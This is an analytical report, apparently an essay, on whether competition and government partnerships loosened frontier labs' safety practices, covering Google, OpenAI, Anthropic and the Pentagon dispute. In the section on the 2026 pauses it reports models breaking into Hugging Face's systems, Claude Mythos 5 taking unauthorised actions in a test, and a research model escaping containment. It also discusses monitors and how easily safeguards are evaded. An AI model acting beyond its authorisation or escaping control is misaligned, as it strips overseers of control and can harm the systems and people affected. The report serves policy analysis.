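Some evidence suggests that faster progress does not by itself make leads longer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. During the faster period, the lead began to pass from one lab to another every few weeks. However, the speed-up coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which other labs learned to build within months. Progress that came from a lab's private AI researchers might be much harder to copy.

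The acceleration also means that a company six months behind in 2026 trails by nearly twice as many points as one that was six months behind in 2023. Customers have coped so far because older models are still good enough for plenty of work, but they might not if the gap grew to several years' worth of progress.

Every recovery also happened during an investment boom. Anthropic, Meta and Google could all get as much money as they needed while they were behind. No frontier lab has yet tried to catch up after investors lost interest in the whole industry. OpenAI may be the first if AI shares keep falling and its funding round stays open.

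Public rankings would not show a permanent lead at first, because Epoch AI can only score models it can test. OpenAI and Anthropic could have the same score on Epoch AI's index while one of them was a year ahead with unreleased models. The earliest outside sign might be in the financial results, if one lab's costs fell and its products improved much faster than its spending on compute could explain.

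## Was competition the reason labs changed their safety rules and practice?

Most labs that fell behind have survived, but their leaders couldn't have known they would, so fear of ruin could still have affected their decisions. Since 2022, several labs have loosened their safety promises or cut the time they spend on tests. Competition may have caused these changes, or the labs may have used it to justify changes they already wanted to make.

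### What each answer predicts

If competition caused the changes, we would expect a lab to change its rules soon after a rival's advance, dropping burdensome rules and keeping those that are easy to follow. If it was a justification instead, we would also expect labs to loosen their rules when rivals have made no recent advances, and to give other reasons for doing so.

The timing of a rule change is limited evidence that competition caused it, because rivals advance so often. The recent median time between new leaders on Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. If a new leader appeared exactly that often, four days in every seven would fall within four weeks of the latest change, so a lab that revised its rules on a random day would usually seem to be reacting to a rival. Timing is therefore informative mainly when a rival's advance was exceptional or when people inside the lab mentioned it.

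A lab that drops a safety rule to cut costs isn't necessarily responding to competition, since a company with no rivals would also like to save money. It helps to separate rules that cost money from rules that cause delay. A monopolist can tolerate a three-month delay fairly easily, but a lab with a rival a few weeks behind will find it much harder. Competition should therefore do the most damage to rules that cause delay.

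### Google after ChatGPT

Google is the clearest and oldest case. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January Google was changing how it reviewed AI products. Khaleej Times carried a New York Times report on an internal presentation that described the changes. Under a fast-track process called "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI products more quickly. It would also find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. "Recalibrate" could mean accepting more risk or less, but the rest of the plan was about going faster.

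In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. The next month, members of Google's review team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google soon opened Bard to the public as an "experiment". Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to more senior staff.

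*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in Communications Today, reports that Microsoft also received internal warnings. In about May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, ethicists and other employees wrote that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023 anyway, about six weeks before Google released Bard.

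Google changed a time-consuming step in its process after a rival made an exceptional advance. This episode would be hard to explain without competition. But the reviewers were worried about false and unfair answers, which Google could fix after the launch. A company that launches despite such worries might still stop if its reviewers warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

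### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

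The reply is plausible for automated tests, since a lab that has already built a set can rerun them on the next model in days. But automation does much less for outside experts, who need time with the model to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A fixed launch date is a problem however fast the tests are, because acting on a worrying result would mean overturning a plan that the whole company is working towards.

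The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. The omission looks more like a choice about which models the rules cover than a result of haste, since OpenAI published a system card for its stronger o3 model two days later. But a lab under competitive pressure has an obvious reason to exempt more models.

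OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 was an open reaction to a competitor. About two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. According to press reports of the memo, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. The episode is good evidence that rivals affect OpenAI's schedule, but the postponed projects were commercial, so it is weak evidence that rivals affect its safety work.

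### Four accounts of Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is harder to explain, because the company and its staff gave several accounts of it in the same week.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the evidence of danger was too unclear. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other labs and governments to act. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

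Its second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that its policy's future requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

None of these reasons is about a rival's product. Yet Kaplan talked to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead", and Anthropic opened the policy with the problem of one lab pausing while others carry on. Karnofsky (2026) gave a fourth account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the rewrite was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, and that it was not a response to high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation. He said that his post gave his own view and the announcement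 gave the leadership's, and that he believed both were honest.

Anthropic was acting on a forecast of what competitors would do. Its policy says that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That situation begins with a careful lab pausing, and in February 2026 no leading lab had done so. Kaplan's remark can sound as though competitors had already forced Anthropic to act, but he said "if", which is consistent with the policy. A forecast can cause a decision, but it doesn't leave the same evidence as a reaction to a rival's release, so the timing test can't detect its influence.

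### When "too hard" means "too slow"

As Karnofsky explains it, Anthropic's third reason, that the requirement was impossible to meet, also involves competition. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. So the requirement was impossible only for a company that meant to keep developing models at something like its current speed.

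He thought such a slowdown would be a bad idea for Anthropic, but "perhaps" a good one if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. He wrote that some companies not far behind would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". A pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He led the rewrite, and here he comes close to saying directly that Anthropic might have acted differently without rivals.

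But Karnofsky had thought this for years. He worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, and METR had already proposed an exception for careful labs whose rivals rushed ahead. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Competition therefore shaped the policy from the beginning, so it is a poor explanation for any change of mind at Anthropic. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

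The timing fits events inside the company better than outside ones. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining full-time, so rivals' releases a year later are unlikely to have triggered it. The same applies to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was under way when the rewrite came out. Meanwhile, the thresholds that carried burdensome requirements were getting closer. Anthropic published the rewrite two weeks after hesitantly ruling that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold.

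The changes do fit the prediction about time. Anthropic kept its protections against biological and chemical misuse, which cost money but were already built, and added regular risk reports, which take a lot of staff time. But it gave up the one promise that could have stopped it from training new models. A company with no fear of competitors might also have disliked that promise, but it would have had less reason to drop it.

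### How the claim may have worked through government

The claim that falling behind means economic ruin could also have affected Anthropic's policy without anyone at Anthropic believing it. Many American officials thought that safety rules would help China catch up, and Congress passed no law that would make every lab meet Anthropic's standards. Without such a law, Anthropic couldn't count on its rivals to match its safeguards, and a promise to pause alone became harder to keep.

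Karnofsky's experience supports part of this story. In policy discussions, he found that officials cared enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. He thought it was much easier to get a law requiring what labs already did than one requiring something new. He also recalls that labs adopted the first policies when hopes for regulation were near their highest, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit in late 2023. People who expected laws to follow soon could promise more, because they expected their rivals to eventually have to make the same sacrifices.

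But he says the poor outlook for regulation was already well known by 2026. That outlook helps explain why Anthropic thought the promise was no longer worth keeping, but it explains much less well why Anthropic dropped it that month. The lack of laws also had other causes, since some of the officials' objections to regulation had nothing to do with China.

### Earlier changes with other explanations

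Anthropic had already loosened parts of its policy in 2024 and 2025, and it explained those changes differently.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full rounds of tests every six months instead of every three | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| October 2024 | Its basic security standard no longer covers distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers | Models under that standard were not yet potentially dangerous |
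| March 2025 | It no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Its stronger security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | So few employees could steal a model that the risk hardly changes |

*From the changelog that Anthropic attached to its policy.*

These explanations are all about testing and risk. That fits the second answer, because if it is right, labs would also loosen rules without blaming competitors. Anthropic also tightened the policy in places, for instance by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An organisation that revises a new kind of policy every few months will drop some rules just because they worked badly.

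One change from October 2024, the footnote about rivals without similar protections, did concern competitors. The changelog describes about a dozen changes in that version but omits this one, so a reader who relied on the official list of reasons would have concluded that competition played no part. The lab may have thought the footnote unimportant because it extended an existing exception.

The May 2025 change is the most suspicious of the four because of its timing. On May 14, Anthropic made its stronger security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against the kind of thief that is hardest to stop. It applied the standard for the first time that same month, to Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written as the model came out, relays a TIME report that evaluators had found the model might help novices make biological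 weapons. Anthropic's policy barred it from releasing such a model without the stronger protections, so it relaxed the standard just when it needed to meet it.

Karnofsky partly supports this suspicion. He says that some people at Anthropic had thought the standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". That time depended on when the company wanted to release its next model, so the release schedule probably influenced the standard, and competition probably influenced the schedule. The official reason may still be correct, because a handful of disloyal engineers is a smaller danger than millions of users with an unguarded model.

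In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers silently changing a policy just before a release worse than openly withdrawing a promise. By that standard, the February 2026 rewrite was the more honourable change, though it gave up far more.

### When labs accepted costs or delay

If competition always won, labs would never take on a safety cost that their rivals avoided. They have done so several times.

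Anthropic put its stronger protections into force in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low, though it had no proof that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial and a lot of other work, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had to build classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges, into its products, persuade the partners that resell its models to run them too, and deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. It described the burden as "reasonable" for the company.

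People disagree about how much Anthropic's protections improved safety. A commenter on Karnofsky's post believes that a determined user can get around any lab's safeguards with roughly 10 hours of effort, which is very little for someone building a weapon, but admits to having spent only about five hours thinking about it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the protections were worth all the attention they received, but he is confident that Anthropic would not have built them without something like its policy. The important point about competition is that Anthropic built them without waiting for its rivals.

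Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos models. It loses some sales this way but very little research time, because it can still use a restricted model to help build the next one. If a lab mainly fears losing its technical lead, restricted access and classifiers are among the precautions that set it back least.

Delays are a stronger test. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight OpenAI model a week before its planned release. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open weight AI model* reports that he wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that this was the second postponement. A lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so the case for extra tests was unusually good. The model was also a sideline for OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models.

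### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 affected its main business at a bad time. Yicai's *OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks") reported the pause alongside figures that had just disappointed the company's investors.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| OpenAI's operating loss | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion |

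OpenAI stopped training even though its shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Under a simple competition explanation, a lab in this position would be the last to stop.

There are reasons not to make too much of the pause. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 came out the following month, so OpenAI still had a new model to offer customers. Some online sceptics quoted by Yicai suspected that the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. But OpenAI had more obvious reasons to stop. Several of its models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

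Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own. Because the two leading labs slowed down in the same summer, neither found out how much it would lose by slowing down alone.

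In February, Karnofsky wrote that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. His prediction has held up reasonably well. Both pauses lasted weeks, and both companies stopped after their models misbehaved in the real world, rather than after a test result crossed a threshold in a written policy. OpenAI did cite its framework, but as one of two reasons. It paused training again in September, after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on the 20th (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)).

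A company can justify a pause more easily after an accident, because it has victims and lawyers to deal with and a specific fault to fix, and its investors will be more willing to accept a delay. Until then, the harm from going too fast is a probability that managers can dispute. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that next time the labs should slow down "proactively", before a model gets out of control.

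Nolan also suggests that the two companies, both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, had begun competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If Nolan is right, competition gave them reasons both to slow down and to keep going, and a pause could be good for business as long as it was short.

Anthropic says that in April, before the accidents, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work. This was expensive, because those engineers could have been building things to sell. But better security also stops rivals from stealing Anthropic's models, so even this decision wasn't purely a sacrifice.

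### What staff have said

Karnofsky, who defends Anthropic, gives the most useful testimony about pressure on safety decisions. He says that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced the company to pause, which would have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

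People seldom volunteer that their employer's risk assessments were under that kind of strain, so Karnofsky's admission deserves weight, though he was also using it to argue for his rewrite. The strain matters because a threshold decision is a judgment that outsiders mostly can't check. If the staff who made it knew that one answer would badly damage the company, they might have leaned towards the other without being told to and without noticing. We can't tell whether that happened from his denial or from critics' suspicions.

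His solution was to remove the automatic pause, so that staff could describe a danger frankly without shutting down their own company. The new rule makes honesty easier by attaching fewer consequences to it, but a frank report that a model is dangerous doesn't protect anybody unless someone acts on it.

The commenter on Karnofsky's post remembers the old policy differently. By this account, Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding and that outsiders should hold the company to its thresholds. When the commenter doubted that any lab could keep out state-backed hackers, employees replied that Anthropic was on track to do it and was ready to pause if it failed. These are one person's recollections of private conversations, but Karnofsky agrees that the impression was widespread.

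Although the commenter is angry with Anthropic, this testimony supports the company's explanation more than the one based on competition. The commenter thought the security promise was unachievable on almost any view, so Anthropic would have to wreck itself or rewrite the policy. The complaint was never that Anthropic "would try too hard to stay competitive". If the commenter is right, the mistake was making the promise, and competition mainly determined how soon the company would have to admit it.

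More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Kaplan, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Kaplan's signature makes his remark to TIME look more sincere, since someone who only wanted an excuse to hurry would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down. It is still weak evidence, because signing a letter doesn't delay a model, and a lab that cared only about profit might also want its rivals slowed.

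Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. But he said that companies needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic has said that it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to slow down together as soon as possible, which addresses his first point. On preventive controls, Anthropic and OpenAI both point to new systems that monitor what a model does and can stop it. OpenAI also has a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't explain it within 30 minutes.

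### Why motive is hard to establish

Outsiders learn about a rushed test when an unhappy employee talks to a journalist, and about a delay when the company announces it. They don't hear about tests that took the right amount of time. The public record could therefore exaggerate both the recklessness and the caution of labs, and counting episodes on each side won't show how often competition overrides safety concerns.

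"Reason" is also ambiguous here, because competition can affect when a lab does something it would have done eventually, or whether it does it at all. Google would surely have released a chatbot at some point, but without ChatGPT its reviewers' objections might have delayed it by months, so competition clearly affected the timing. Anthropic's promise is different, because a lab with no rivals might have kept it. Karnofsky thinks a long pause could have made sense without rivals, but he cannot know whether a company with investors and huge compute contracts would have gone through with one.

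Private documents written before a decision would be better evidence than anything labs have said since. The Microsoft emails of 2019 are valuable for that reason, and they became public only because of a lawsuit. For Anthropic's rewrite and the pauses of 2026, outsiders have only announcements, interviews and one unusually candid blog post. Future cases may be easier to judge because of the new rules on what Anthropic's risk reports must include about rivals.

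## Do government partnerships loosen or tighten labs' limits?

The court record in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon includes private emails that Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged between December 2025 and March 2026 about what the military could do with Claude.

Some people think a government that fears losing to China will press its partner labs to drop any rule that gets in its way. Others think a government that relies on a lab's models will demand more testing and tighter security, because it suffers if the models fail or a foreign power steals them.

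Both can be right, because labs have limits on use as well as protections against catastrophe. Limits on use are terms that restrict what a customer may do with a model. Protections against catastrophe are the tests, filters and security measures that guard against accidents, theft and mass-casualty weapons. A government customer is itself bound by the limits on use, but most of the protections restrict other people, so it has a reason to fight the limits and still ask for better protections.

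### What the Pentagon asked for

In a January 9 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. A lab that signed such a contract could no longer forbid any lawful military use of its AI.

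Hegseth was also willing to accept more accidents, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and he wanted the latest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. Because the clock starts at release, this rule doesn't push labs to release sooner, but it leaves the military's own testers very little time.

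The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic substantially loosened its limits for the government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the military's terms had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

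The partnership had also weakened a technical protection. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Few governments would let a company watch their classified work, so serving any such customer probably requires some of this loosening.

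In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions before Claude went on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for military and civilian staff. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Its objection to surveillance did not depend on how well Claude worked. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

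Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, was that today's models are "simply not reliable enough". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. By his account, the Pentagon did not accept. This limit on use also protects against accidents, so a government that insists on removing it gains more freedom to use the models but takes on a greater risk of accidents.

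Both limits relied on the military keeping its word. The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the military was using Claude. Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, neither limit had slowed the military's adoption of its models.

### From an ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26, and pointed out that with these threats Hegseth was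 treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

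Michael had written the memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified this as the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

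Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A provision against sabotage by an "adversary", which Congress passed after a 2010 report on foreign threats | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" |
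| Early order | Blocked the designation and the wider bans on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then, government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left only their claim that they couldn't trust the company. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael insisted a week after the ruling that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He could say so because the second designation remained in force.

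The D.C. Circuit then upheld that second designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that under the 2018 law a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions.

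This reasoning could extend from limits on use to model training, because a lab that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests also shapes what its customers can do. Government lawyers in the California case repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The ruling concerned a dispute over contract terms, and a court might treat a filter against biological weapons differently. Still, a lab with military customers now has a reason to worry about how officials will interpret a model's refusal.

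Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not restrictions that a company openly states and enforces. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

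### What other labs accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

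The head of a rival company that just lost a customer isn't a neutral judge of the deal. A working technical safeguard can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. But a contract gives a company grounds to object if it learns that a customer has broken the terms, which a weak safeguard may not.

Annett and Giordano write that the Pentagon also planned to put xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. *AI AND THE DOD*, by garymarklevin, reprints a Pentagon statement praising model developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for Pentagon missions. This wording suggests that the Pentagon's AI partners accepted its terms, but this is the buyer's description, and the contracts may differ in detail.

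Some employees disagreed with what their companies were doing. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Anthropic. By mid-June it had switched at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. A government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish the switch by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

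Government purchasing could cause a race to the bottom even if no lab falls behind technically, because the buyer only needs a second supplier with a good enough model and looser terms. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but it did not stop the military from trying another company's model for the same purpose. Like one lab's safeguards against terrorists, one lab's limits on use only work well if other labs have them too.

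### When governments asked for more protection

The Pentagon partnership also made Anthropic meet stricter standards. Before the dispute, the military's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then cleared it for Top Secret work. Whenever Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations before approving it for operations. People who expect partnerships to tighten safety would predict this, although the tests served the military's needs and not necessarily the public's.

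Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate on dangerous capabilities during the lawsuits. In April, Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, for cyberdefence. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on April 17, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Officials who supposedly feared sabotage by Anthropic were thus inviting the company to help with cybersecurity, and the California judge counted this against the government.

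Limits on use and protections against catastrophe can evidently change independently, since Anthropic and the government worked together on protections while fighting in court over limits on use. But the Mythos briefings are better evidence that Anthropic was willing to warn officials than that officials demanded safety.

Government testers can also influence what a lab does. One of the two incidents that led Anthropic to pause some training in the summer of 2026 happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's job is to test models, so it has less reason than the Pentagon to treat a worrying result as an obstacle.

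The US government intervened much more forcefully on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order and calls it unprecedented. Anthropic then disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Fable 5 had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index only three days earlier, so the order led to the country's top-ranked model going offline, even though the administration says America must win the AI race.

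About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the controls completely on June 30, 18 days after they took effect, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick's wording suggests that the government cared about who could reach the models, which matters for theft and misuse. But the order sorted people by nationality, so it did nothing to stop American criminals or models that misbehave on their own. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the controls had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one. The order came without warning and ended 18 days later, which makes it hard for a lab to plan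 its safety work around such orders.

Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation. That same weekend, Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown the company out of its building "forever". But a government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably not have lifted the controls so soon.

Most of these events fit the idea that governments resist limits on themselves and favour limits on others. Hegseth's tolerance of imperfect alignment doesn't fit, because soldiers would be among the first to suffer if a military model failed. Fear of losing a race can apparently lead a government to accept dangers to its own people as well.

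Government pressure explains less of Anthropic's behavior. In February, the company refused to give up two limits on use that the Pentagon wanted removed. It also dropped its promise to pause, but that promise was not part of the dispute.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost little in direct sales. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. At $100 million a year, that was about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue that Particle News reports for February. Anthropic had already given up more by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars.

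The bigger danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It estimated the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

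Even that would probably not have ruined the company. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter only matches its third, it will take in about $50 billion for the year. A loss of, say, $5 billion would be a tenth of that.

The refusal did not put off investors either. Three months later they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and in November the company completed its record share sale. According to Nolan, it still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections because of the dispute.

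Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered. The California judge replied that the rise reflected the March order blocking the government's measures. The judge was right about the widest measures, but the D.C. Circuit had left the other designation in force. In April that court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic grew rapidly while that designation stood and the Pentagon was replacing Claude, so a frontier lab can evidently afford to lose the military as a customer.

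Nobody knows whether Anthropic could have survived the boycott that Hegseth announced. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military, and they also supply much of Anthropic's compute and bring in nearly half its revenue through their marketplaces. If the courts had let Hegseth make them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic might have lost that compute and revenue within months. The California judge ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order this, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* had said the same on the day he announced the boycott.

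That ruin would have come from government punishment rather than from falling behind. A lab deciding whether to refuse a government has to consider how far the courts will protect it, as well as what its rivals will do.

Refusing the Pentagon also cost Anthropic money, but it didn't slow the company's work. Anthropic kept training new models and took the lead on Epoch AI's index less than four months after Hegseth's announcement. Other labs can take this as evidence that they can turn down a powerful customer without falling behind, but because Anthropic didn't stop training, they can learn very little from it about whether they could pause.

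## Can rival labs slow down together?

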